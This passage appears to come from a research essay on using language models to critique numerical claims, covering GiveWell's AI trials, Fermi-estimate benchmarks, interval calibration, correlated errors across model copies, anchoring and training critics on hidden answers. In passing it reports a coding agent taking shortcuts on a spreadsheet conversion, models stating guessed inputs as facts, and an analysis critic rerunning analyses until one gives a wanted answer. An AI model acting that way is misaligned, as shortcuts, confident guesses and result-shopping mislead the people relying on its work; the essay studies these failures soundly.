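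Tsondo compares his system's 28 out of 31, or 90%, with GiveWell's 15–30%. The two percentages measure different things, because GiveWell's specialists decided whether a critique was worth their time, while in Tsondo's system other copies of a language model decided whether it was true and defensible. A true and defensible critique can still make no difference to a grant. Tsondo warns that such a high rate may mean his filters are too permissive. This explanation became more likely when he later ran the system on bed nets, where GiveWell's specialists had found almost nothing new, and every critique survived. GiveWell's water team could check this by grading the 28 critiques as it graded its own.

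A commenter asked whether GiveWell's analysis could have leaked into the system. Tsondo answered that his model's training data ended too early and that the verifier didn't consult GiveWell. But he had given the system GiveWell's published AI critiques, which already included one of his four critical findings, a parasite that resists chlorine. He added a real citation and a link to the spreadsheet for that finding, which is useful but isn't independent discovery.

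Another commenter noted that GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT whereas Tsondo used Claude, so the model might explain the improvement. Tsondo replied that any decent model would have done as well, and that Claude's main advantage was in writing and running code. GiveWell had also tried a version of Claude without getting results like his, which slightly supports his view. Running GiveWell's original prompt on his model would test this better than either argument does.

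A program that changes an input in the real spreadsheet and reads off the total cannot make up the total, but it can still make the mistake in the deworming critique. If told to make the benefit fall by 12% a year and leave everything else alone, it would report a cut of 68% without any arithmetic errors. To avoid this, the critic has to identify which other inputs came from the same data as the one it is changing, and change those too. A developer could require a model to list them before it runs anything. The critic also has to choose the new value, and if it picks a range for no good reason, the resulting range of totals will look better founded than it is.

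### What GiveWell did next

GiveWell at first decided against more elaborate systems because it expected only marginal gains, but it has since built one. According to Phillips, most copies of the model in the new system play different critical "personas", and a few more do quality control. He said the new system performs better than the version in the trial, but didn't say by how much.

The spreadsheets remain an obstacle. GiveWell's most complex models often have more than 1,500 lines and ten or more tabs, and Phillips thinks AI would help most with these. He tried several times to have Claude Code, a programming tool, convert them into databases, but it took shortcuts or ran out of room for the text. Tsondo did get code to run on them, but he had to write separate rules for reading each one because their layouts were inconsistent. GiveWell intends to keep using spreadsheets because they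 are simple and the public can read them.

In August 2026 GiveWell said that it had trained an AI model that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models, under human oversight, and saves its staff some tedious checking. It reported "more limited success" with using AI to criticise its research. A reviewer can confirm a spreadsheet error by looking at the cell, usually without needing a view on the effects of deworming. But GiveWell needed three surveys, ten other studies and eight months to confirm that a benefit modelled as constant should have been modelled as declining.

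## How accurately language models estimate quantities from scratch

Unlike GiveWell, most people who state a number don't publish their working, so a critic who doubts the number has to build a calculation from nothing, as with the piano tuners. Sentinel (2026), a benchmark website, shows one such attempt by a language model in full. The question was what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The model, which the site doesn't name, took four steps:

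1. It chose the factors. It divided the volume of concrete by the volume of the canyon, then broke each volume down into quantities it might know.
2. It supplied the inputs from memory: 2.5–7 billion tonnes of concrete a year at 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, and a canyon about 450 km long, 12–18 km wide and 1.2–1.8 km deep. It assumed that the canyon fills 30–50% of a box that size, because the sides slope.
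3. It converted the units, from tonnes and cubic kilometres to cubic metres.
4. It wrote the arithmetic as a short program, which gave a middle estimate and a 90% interval.

The middle estimate was just under 0.05% of the canyon. Sentinel's own answer, based on published figures, is about 0.28%, or six times as much. The model's estimate of the canyon's volume was only about 10% too low, and its units and arithmetic were correct. Nearly all the error came from its figure for tonnes of concrete, which should have been about 28 billion. The world makes 4.0–4.2 billion tonnes of cement a year, and cement is only about a seventh of concrete by weight, so the model had probably used the figure for cement. Its 90% interval, roughly 0.02% to 0.09%, did not include the right answer.

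The other steps can fail too. A critic can choose factors that leave something out, as the estimate of 54 tuners left out pianos in schools and churches. Mistakes with units tend to be larger. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) dropped one small model from their main analysis because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. They required some answers in natural logarithms, and warned in the instructions that entering 30 for $30, instead of its logarithm, 3.4, would give an estimate of about $10 trillion.

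Arithmetic errors matter less for Fermi estimates than chatbots' scores on calculation tests suggest. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations, and they got only 45–63% right. Of the errors, 35% were in rounding, which hardly matters in a Fermi estimate, and another 33% were calculation mistakes, most of which a model can avoid by running code.

### Scores on realFP

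The best-known test of Fermi estimates is realFP, the set of real-world questions from *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* An answer's score is

max(0, 1 − |log error|/3).

The estimate for the canyon was one-sixth of the true value, a log error of −0.78, so it would score 1 − 0.78/3, or 0.74. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. Unlike the Science Olympiad rule, this formula also deducts for small errors, so an answer twice the true value scores 0.90.

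In 2021, the best language model that researchers had trained for the task scored 0.21, slightly less than answering every question with the same number would score. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* reports scores of 0.40 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were released from 2022 to 2024. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on clear, concise questions and 0.35 on the rest.

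Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports a more recent score, an average of 0.61 in May 2026. It also doesn't name the model, so the score is only a rough guide. The median was 0.74, so half the answers were within a factor of about six of the answer key. The average is lower because some answers were very far off.

Questions that took five or more steps to solve scored about the same as questions that took one or two. The size of the answer made more difference. The average score was 0.67 when the true value was between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 when it was above a billion, and 0.39 when it was below 1. The last group had only 53 questions, but the result is discouraging for critics, because many disputed claims are about rates and probabilities.

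Some of the answer keys are wrong. Sentinel found a physics question whose official solution uses the wrong formula, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) flagged 5.5% of the keys as possible errors. A perfect estimator would therefore score somewhat less than 1. The 15 small models tested in that paper reached the right order of magnitude on only 12–34% of the questions.

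### Intervals that are too narrow

A rough estimate can still be useful if the critic says how rough it is. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this. Its benchmark, FermiEval, consists of Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). Three small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, had to give a range of powers of ten that would contain the answer at a given level of confidence.

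The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised this rate. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90% confidence and 64% of the time when they asked for 99%.

Coverage alone is a poor target, because an interval from zero to infinity always contains the answer. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it. Lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is one minus the stated confidence. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20.

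The critic who put the number of piano tuners between 7 and 390 with 90% confidence gave an interval 1.75 orders of magnitude wide. If the true number is 350, it lies inside the interval, and the score is 1.75. A bolder critic who said 27 to 108 would have an interval only 0.60 wide, but 350 is 0.51 orders of magnitude above the top of it. The penalty is 20 × 0.51, which brings the score to 10.8. If the true number were 100, both intervals would contain it, and the bolder critic would have the better score, 0.60 against 1.75.

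The interval score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest intervals do best on average. Moving one end of a 90% interval outwards by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the score, but it also subtracts 2 if the true value lies beyond the new end. This is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The critic therefore does best with an honest 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance beyond each end.

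Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. They ran a model on practice questions and measured how far each true answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. They then widened every new interval by the distance that would have made 99% of the practice intervals contain the true answer. This restored coverage to about 99% and cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score by 54%, from 238 to 109. Across the three models, the score fell by an average of 59% for 99% intervals and 25% for 90% intervals.

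The correction adds the same width to every interval, so readers can't use it to tell which estimates are bad. The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble the practice questions, so a developer who calibrated a critic on Olympiad questions would have no guarantee when using it on hospital budgets.

GPT-4o-mini's written intervals seem to have understated its uncertainty. When Epstein and colleagues instead built intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, coverage rose to between 85% and 90%. They hypothesize that when a model writes an interval, it uses only part of the range it would otherwise rate as plausible.

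### What an estimate is worth in data

An estimate to the nearest power of ten is good enough for some questions, but many disputes are about averages, where an error of 20% matters. Renda and colleagues tested models on 178 statistics of this kind. They calculated 74 from an American health survey, 61 from a database of company funding and 43 from job advertisements. Most described a randomly chosen subgroup, such as American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so the answer was unlikely to be in a model's training data. The models had no search tools.

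Renda and colleagues asked six models, all released by 2025, to give a full probability distribution for each statistic. For comparison, they also estimated each statistic using only a few random records from the same subgroup. They concluded that a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five records.

Five records give only a rough estimate. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people will typically miss the true average by about 9 kg. That is still accurate enough to reject a claim that the average is 150 kg, and the model needed no data to reach that accuracy.

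The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than the estimate from random records.

| Source of the statistics | Model closer than 5 records | Model closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 38% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% |
| Job advertisements | 37% | 9% |

For company funding, the model does no worse against an average of 30 records than against an average of fewer, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even a 30-record average unreliable. For salaries, a handful of job advertisements usually gave a better estimate than the model did.

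In all three fields, estimates that combined five records with o4-mini's distribution beat estimates from the five records alone about 70% of the time. A critic with a little data should therefore use that data to adjust the model's estimate instead of choosing between the two.

The models' stated uncertainty was a less reliable guide to their accuracy. In the health survey they tended to be more accurate when more confident, but not consistently for funding or salaries. They also tended to guess too high. Changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

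### Models from 2026

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 more recent models on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The questions came from news articles about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles and had to give 90% intervals.

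None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Companies have released stronger models since, so coverage has probably improved.

Qin and Andriushchenko also ran the models without search, with and without a short background note. Background generally helped. Search helped the weaker models further, but the leading models gained little from it. The models couldn't run code in any of these settings, so the results don't show how much a calculator or a simulation would add.

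As on realFP, large numbers were harder to estimate. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was above 100,000. Telling the model what level of confidence to use was an easy way to improve coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt didn't specify a level and 75% when it specified 90%.

These were forecasts, whereas a critic usually disputes a number that already exists. Nobody could have known the silver shortage exactly in advance, so the size of the models' errors is weak evidence of how well they would estimate the number of piano tuners. The coverage results apply more readily to existing quantities, because a forecaster who is unsure of the future can always give a wider interval.

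Models also estimate better when they have comparable cases to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave models the success rates of about 20 AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate the rate of one more agent. Across three such benchmarks, estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to give a range for how well an algorithm would perform. For seven of them, the ranges contained the true value less often than random ranges did. GPT-5's ranges contained it 15.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for random ranges.

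So a critic of the piano claim might get a more accurate estimate by looking up the number of tuners in Boston and Houston and scaling by population than by multiplying guesses about Chicago.

### Guessed inputs

The cement mistake would have been less harmful if the model had declined to give a figure for world concrete production. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often models guess when they can't recall the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

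The leading models differ widely. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a large improvement on the 92% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Overall reliability has improved quickly. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The best models were slightly above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54 on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions.

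Suppose a calculation needs five inputs and a model knows each with 90% probability. If it guesses wrongly at 51% of the inputs it doesn't know, 5.1% of all its inputs are wrong guesses, and 23% of its estimates contain at least one. If it guesses wrongly at only 4% of the inputs it doesn't know, 2% of its estimates contain a wrong guess.

Fermi estimates need guesses, and a model that declined to guess at piano ownership would never produce a number. A guess does harm when it looks like a fact, so a critic can state it as a wide range, or leave the input open and report its break-even value. The test also doesn't measure how close wrong answers are, which matters because an input that is 20% too high hardly affects a Fermi estimate.

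### A tool that answers with its own number

At least one public tool already responds to some claims with its own figure. RoastMyPost, which launched in December 2025, runs several automatic checks on blog posts and puts comments beside the text. Its forecast check looks for predictions that state a probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that this bill passes by June". It rewrites each one as a precise question, searches the web, queries language models several times and calculates its own probability. It flags the prediction if this probability is very different from the blog author's.

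The check handles only yes-or-no events with percentages, which are uncommon in blog posts. It can't give a competing estimate of a cost or a count. It sometimes makes mistakes because it works with limited context and a very simple prompt. The developer describes the whole tool as experimental, with a significant rate of false alarms, and recommends it for finding passages that a person should look at again.

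RoastMyPost's separate fact check looks up other numbers instead of estimating them. On one early user's post, it seems to have confused the number of chickens and shrimp that people kill with the number alive at any one time. A critic that makes this mistake will produce a competing estimate that appears to thoroughly refute the claim but is for a different quantity.

### Which claims a model can contest

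The further a claim is from the truth, the more likely a model's estimate is to improve on it. The table assumes that the model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle column uses the median error from Sentinel's realFP test, a factor of six. The last column assumes a median error of a factor of two, which a model might achieve if it looked up its main inputs.

| The claim is wrong by a factor of | Chance that the model is closer, typical error of 6 | Chance that the model is closer, typical error of 2 |
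|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 97% |
| 100 | 91% | Over 99% |

The 91% is probably too high for that model, because its worst errors were larger than a bell curve would predict. The best models of late 2026 may well be more accurate than the middle column suggests, but nobody seems to have published their realFP scores.

On these figures, a model working from memory can usefully contest a claim that is wrong by a factor of 100, and it has a modest advantage at a factor of ten. Such errors include confusing millions with billions or a monthly figure with a yearly one. At a factor of three, roughly the gap between the claim of 1,000 tuners and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 350, the model needs to look up relevant data before contesting the claim.

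Estimating from scratch is usually the wrong way to check for smaller errors. The deworming dispute was about whether to cut a figure by 10% or 60%, and an independent estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two could not have settled it. Nor could such an estimate show whether a risk ratio of 1.3 should be 1. A critic should instead change an input in the author's own calculation or work out how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result. Familiar averages, such as people's weights, are an exception, because a model may know them to within 10 or 20%.

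Readers can't tell from the gap between two numbers which one is wrong. When a blogger's guess and a model's estimate differ by a factor of ten, either could be wrong. But if the model's estimate differs that much from a national statistics office's figure, the model has probably made a mistake and should check its definitions and units before publishing a correction.

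## How much a second estimate adds to the first

When a claim and a competing estimate differ and neither is obviously wrong, a reader can average them. For rough figures, it is best to average the logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root. For 1,000 and 54 piano tuners, this gives 232. If the true number is 350, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count, 232 is 34% too low, much closer than either original number.

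The average works well here because one number is too high and the other too low. If Chicago had only 20 tuners, both would be too high, and the reader would do better to ignore the claim and use 54. A second estimate therefore helps most when its errors are mostly unrelated to those of the first.

### What correlated errors cost

Take two estimators who answer many questions. Suppose that their log errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between their errors is *r*. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

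(σ² + σ² + 2*r*σ²)/4 = σ²(1 + *r*)/2.

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so averaging multiplies it by √((1 + *r*)/2). If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the typical error falls by 29%. If *r* is 1, the second estimate always has the same error as the first, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

Averaging can also increase the error when one estimator is much less accurate than the other. With independent errors, the average is more accurate than the better estimate only if the worse one's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit falls to 1.23 times.

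### Thirty answers from one model

The easiest way to get a second estimate is to ask the same model again. To measure how much this helps, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Most models answered each question about 350 times.

Each error has two parts, an item-level error and a residual. Suppose the true number of piano tuners is 350 and a model, asked three times, answers 3,000, 3,500 and 4,100. Its answers are on average ten times too high, a log error of 1. This is the item-level error, which recurs each time the model is asked. The residuals are what remains of each answer's error, about −0.07, 0 and +0.07. Averaging the three answers removes the residuals but leaves an estimate that is still ten times too high.

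For the median model, item-level error made up 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. At these correlations, averaging two answers would cut the typical error by about 2% with one model and 11% with two.

More answers from the same model hardly help. Teams of thirty copies had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy, and at most 5.4% less. These figures use the average absolute error, with errors capped at five orders of magnitude, so they don't follow the formula exactly. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, a team of thirty would have cut the error by 74–79%.

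Some of the error on individual items is a bias towards the middle of the scale. Each of the 15 models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, and the typical model was unbiased at around two million. The trend for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the more accurate models, implies that it would overestimate a true value of 350 by a factor of roughly 13. A second model would probably err in the same direction, so averaging the two estimates would not remove this bias.

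Correcting for the pull is hard because an estimate of a million could come from a true value of a thousand or a billion. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction on some questions and applied it to others, it reduced a single answer's error by a median of 2.7%. The pull also explains only about a sixth of the item-level error.

Making a model's answers more varied doesn't help much. When four models were set to choose their words more randomly, the spread of their answers quadrupled, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

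### A different model or a different method

A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of those models, but it was no better than the best of the five alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none significantly beat a team of only the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. A developer who can choose only one critic should therefore choose the most accurate, and consider diversity when several are about equally good.

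Commercial models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives the usual range among human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because some of the models' correlation reflects events nobody could have foreseen, which count as errors for every forecaster.

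| Two estimates from | Error correlation | Cut in typical error from averaging them |
|---|---|---|
| The same small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 2% |
| Two commercial models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 6% |
| Two small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 11% |
| Two people (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1–0.3 | 19–26% |
| Independent estimators | 0 | 29% |

It is unclear how much a developer gains by using another company's model for the second estimate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no difference between models of the same family and models of different families. If accurate models make more similar mistakes, combining today's best models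 may help less than combining the small ones did.

Using different methods is another way to get estimates with different errors. In one experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič had each model in a team of five use one of five methods, such as multiplying factors, adjusting a known quantity of the same kind, or taking the middle of a lower and an upper bound. This reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they had tried.

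The estimates got much worse when the models listed their factors and a program multiplied them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, probably because the models chose the wrong factors. When a model writes the final number itself, it can check whether the number is plausible, but a program multiplies bad guesses without that check. A critic that uses code should therefore still compare the result with a rough guess.

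All these results come from small models that had to answer briefly with their reasoning modes switched off. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test models that reason at length or look up their inputs. Such models might make smaller mistakes or repeat the same mistakes less often.

On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer. Their errors correlate across questions because some questions produce large errors every time, whether from gaps in the model's knowledge, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Removing the questions with suspect keys reduced the error that the models shared by only about 5%. A correlation of 0.906 means that asking a model again is unlikely to reveal its mistake, but it doesn't measure how wrong the model is about piano tuners.

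How much a critic's estimate adds depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the claimant's. These figures don't measure that correlation, since they compare models with models or people with people. It is presumably lower when the claimant counted something or consulted an unusual source, and higher when the claimant got the number from a chatbot.

### Debate produces agreement

A developer could have the estimators discuss their two estimates instead of averaging them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's debates, each copy of a model answered alone, then saw its teammates' answers and revised its own twice. In teams of five, this removed 93% of the disagreement. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended with the same number on at least half of the questions.

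Averaging and debate together reduced the item-level error by only 2.1%, and took fifteen times as much computation as a single answer. Copies that revised their answers twice without seeing the others' improved about as much, though they disagreed more afterwards than before. So the small improvement seems to come from revising, and the agreement from seeing the other answers. A reader who hears that five copies of a model discussed the number of piano tuners and settled on 200 has learned little more than if one copy had answered 200.

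Debate may help more when the participants differ. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had groups of three models discuss forecasts. Groups of different models improved their accuracy by about 4%, but the gain was statistically significant only when all the models had the same information. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve.

### The number the critic has already read

A critic normally reads the claim before making its own estimate, which can pull the estimate towards the claim. Psychologists call this anchoring and measure it by showing some people a high number and others a low one, then asking everyone the same question. The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' answers divided by the difference between the two numbers. It is 0 if the numbers had no influence and 1 if the answers differ by as much as the numbers. The index is usually 0.4 to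 0.6 in people.

Suppose a critic would have estimated 54 tuners on its own, but it reads the claim of 1,000 first and its estimate moves halfway to the claim on a logarithmic scale (an index of 0.5), to 232. This may well be more accurate than 54, since the claim is evidence too. But the reader doesn't know that the estimate already reflects the claim. If she takes the geometric mean of 232 and 1,000, she gets 482, which gives the claim three-quarters of the weight. She will also think that the critic and the claimant differ by a factor of about 4, when the critic's own calculation differed from the claim by a factor of 18.5.

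Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, measured anchoring in 11 models. They asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for a very small version of Llama; GPT-4o's was 0.34. Other questions came after an unrelated number, such as a slot machine that stopped on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Across both kinds of question, 22% to 61% showed clear anchoring, depending on the model.

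Anchoring depends heavily on what the model knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on known facts and on invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. The anchoring index was 0 for the known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Bose notes that following the only available number can be reasonable when one knows nothing else. But this pattern means that the less a critic knows about a quantity, the more its competing estimate will repeat the claim.

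In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) showed models a number 1.5 times too high or too low and told them it came from a random-number generator. The number hardly affected two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946. However, GPT-6.1 Sol had already learned many of the answers, so its result doesn't show how much the number would affect it when it had to estimate the answer. A claim in a report also looks more credible than a random number, so it ought to have more influence.

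How researchers test for anchoring can affect what they find. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with 2,430 versions of an anchoring test that vary the model, the prompt, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of outliers. A developer should measure anchoring on the kinds of claims its critic will be given.

### Remedies for anchoring

Huang and colleagues tried several simple remedies for anchoring on two small models, and most worked badly. Telling the models to think carefully increased the share of anchored questions slightly. Giving them relevant background raised it from 35% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Having the models first set a standard for their answer and then reason from it lowered the share from 35% to 25% for Llama but made no difference for Qwen.

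Jhang tested another remedy, asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single number. This lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. The five estimates aren't independent, because the model gives them all in one reply to a prompt that contains the anchor.

Keeping the number out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this with decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, by comparing a model's answers when it knew a person's race and gender with its "blind" answers when it didn't. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore this information left its answers about 20% further from the blind ones than giving no instruction, and asking what it would have decided without the information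 left them more than twice as far away. When the models received the answer of a fresh copy that had never seen the information, they mostly adopted it.

These were yes-or-no decisions, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to estimates. The basic point should, since a copy that has never seen a number cannot anchor on it. Developers can't rely on the model to consult a fresh copy on its own. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for doing so, and it used the tool in only 24–35% of cases when they asked it to disregard race and gender.

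Anchoring can also affect whoever compares the estimates. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines models that grade answers after seeing earlier scores, and argues that seeing those scores makes their grades less independent.

### Second guesses and second teams among people

People also gain little from simply guessing again. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed that people instead assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second guess. They tested this on 101 students at the University of Basel, who guessed the dates of 40 historical events (Bownds, 2009, *How to enhance the wisdom of one*). According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, the average of the two guesses was 4.1% more accurate than the first guess, compared with a gain of 0.3% for students who just guessed twice.

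A critic looking for reasons why 54 might be wrong could think of the pianos in schools and churches, while a plain second guess would probably start again from households. People can also wait until they have partly forgotten their first guess, which makes the second more independent. The closest equivalent for a model is a new conversation, which removes the first answer but leaves the model's knowledge and habits the same. The small models' answers had a correlation of 0.906 even though the copies had not seen each other's work.

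Two analysts given the same data may disagree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) summarises three experiments with human researchers. Twenty-nine teams with one football dataset disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect. Seventy-three teams testing one hypothesis about social policy disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty that a single team would report. If these two sources of uncertainty are equal and independent, an interval that accounts for both would be √2 times as wide as the reported one, or about 40% wider.

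*When AI Analysts Disagree* gave 150 copies of Claude Code ten years of trading data and six hypotheses about market quality. The copies disagreed with each other about as much as the human teams had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reached a similar result, and found that analysts' conclusions also depend on the model and the persona given in the prompt, even among analyses that an AI reviewer judged sound.

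Running the same model again is more informative for a statistical analysis than for a Fermi estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. An analyst makes dozens of choices about which data to drop and which method to use, and many of them are defensible, so repeated runs can reach different results. A Fermi estimate relies on a few remembered facts, which the model recalls in much the same way each time, so copies of the model tend to repeat each other's mistakes. The variation between analyses also makes cheating easier, because a critic who wants a particular answer can keep running analyses until one gives it.

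### Designing for an independent estimate

A developer can make a critic's estimate independent of the claim by dividing the work among copies of a model. The first copy reads the claim and turns it into a question, such as "How many people work as piano tuners within the city limits of Chicago?" The question has to include the definitions but must not hint at the number. A second copy answers the question without seeing the claim and records its answer. A third copy then compares that answer with the claim. If the second copy can search the web, the developer should also block pages that repeat the claim, since it could find the number there.

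The critic should preferably be a different model from any that helped produce the claim, if it is about as accurate. It should also use a different method or different data. If the claimant started from the number of pianos in Boston, the critic could start from the number of tuners. Even a little fresh data can help more than another opinion, as researchers found when they combined estimates based on five records with a model's guess.

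Before averaging the two numbers, the critic should try to explain the gap. In the Grand Canyon example, averaging the model's 0.05% with the correct 0.28% gives 0.12%, but someone who spotted the cement mistake would correct it instead. The critic also shouldn't average a monthly number with a yearly one, or a number for a city with one for its suburbs, because the result wouldn't estimate either quantity.

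Comparing lists of assumptions may not be enough to find why two estimates differ. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the AI analysts' work in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* didn't fit the standard categories, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. Swapping inputs between the two calculations one at a time, as in the deworming dispute, will often show where the difference comes from.

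If the gap remains unexplained and the two estimates seem about equally reliable, it is reasonable to average them. For the piano tuners, that means using 232 for now, with an interval that includes both 54 and 1,000.

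## Rewarding a critic's number against a known answer

A developer who knows the true value of a quantity can score a critic's estimate with a short program, so nobody has to judge whether the critique sounds convincing. It is harder to find thousands of claims whose true values the developer knows and the critic doesn't. These claims could come from statistics that the developer withholds, forecasts that events later settle, or correct calculations to which the developer has added errors.

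### Claims with hidden answers

A developer can withhold a statistic from a database and show the critic a claim about it. If the statistic is in the model's training data, the critic may recall it instead of learning to estimate. Renda and colleagues tested models on random subgroups, which largely avoid this problem, and a developer could make training questions the same way.

The claim can also leak the answer. The quickest way to make a false claim is to multiply the true value by some factor, but if the factor is always ten, the critic will learn to divide by ten. The factors should vary in size and direction. A good share of the claims should also be correct, or the critic will learn to dispute everything.

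Forecasts avoid the memory problem if the events happen after the model's training data ends. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news. All the forecast dates fell after the model's release, and the model could search only articles published by each date. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses questions that are still open and scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

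Old questions can leak their answers in less obvious ways. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, worried that news services misdate articles, so they had another model look for articles that gave away the outcome and dropped the affected questions from their test. Questions such as "Will this happen before December?" close early only if the event happens, so a developer who collects settled questions in June will get too many whose answer is yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

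Forecasts are noisy as well as slow. Suppose a pundit gives an event a 60% chance, a critic says 20%, and the real chance is 30%. The critic is closer, but will look worse than the pundit whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. Training has to average over many events before the better forecaster reliably scores better.

The developer spoils a calculation by changing one input and recalculating everything after it. The Fresno State worksheet divides 150,000 tunings by 1,000 tunings per tuner to get 150 tuners. Changing the rate to 150 tunings per tuner a year gives 1,000 tuners, which is the original claim. A program can then check whether the critic recovered the answer of 150 and whether it found the altered input. But if the developer forgets to update a later line, the critic can spot the mismatch without knowing anything about pianos. The worksheet may also be wrong about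 Chicago, in which case the recovered answer would be wrong too.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a critic on estimates with deliberately planted errors. The closest precedent is the work of McAleese and colleagues, who had contractors plant bugs in computer code.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

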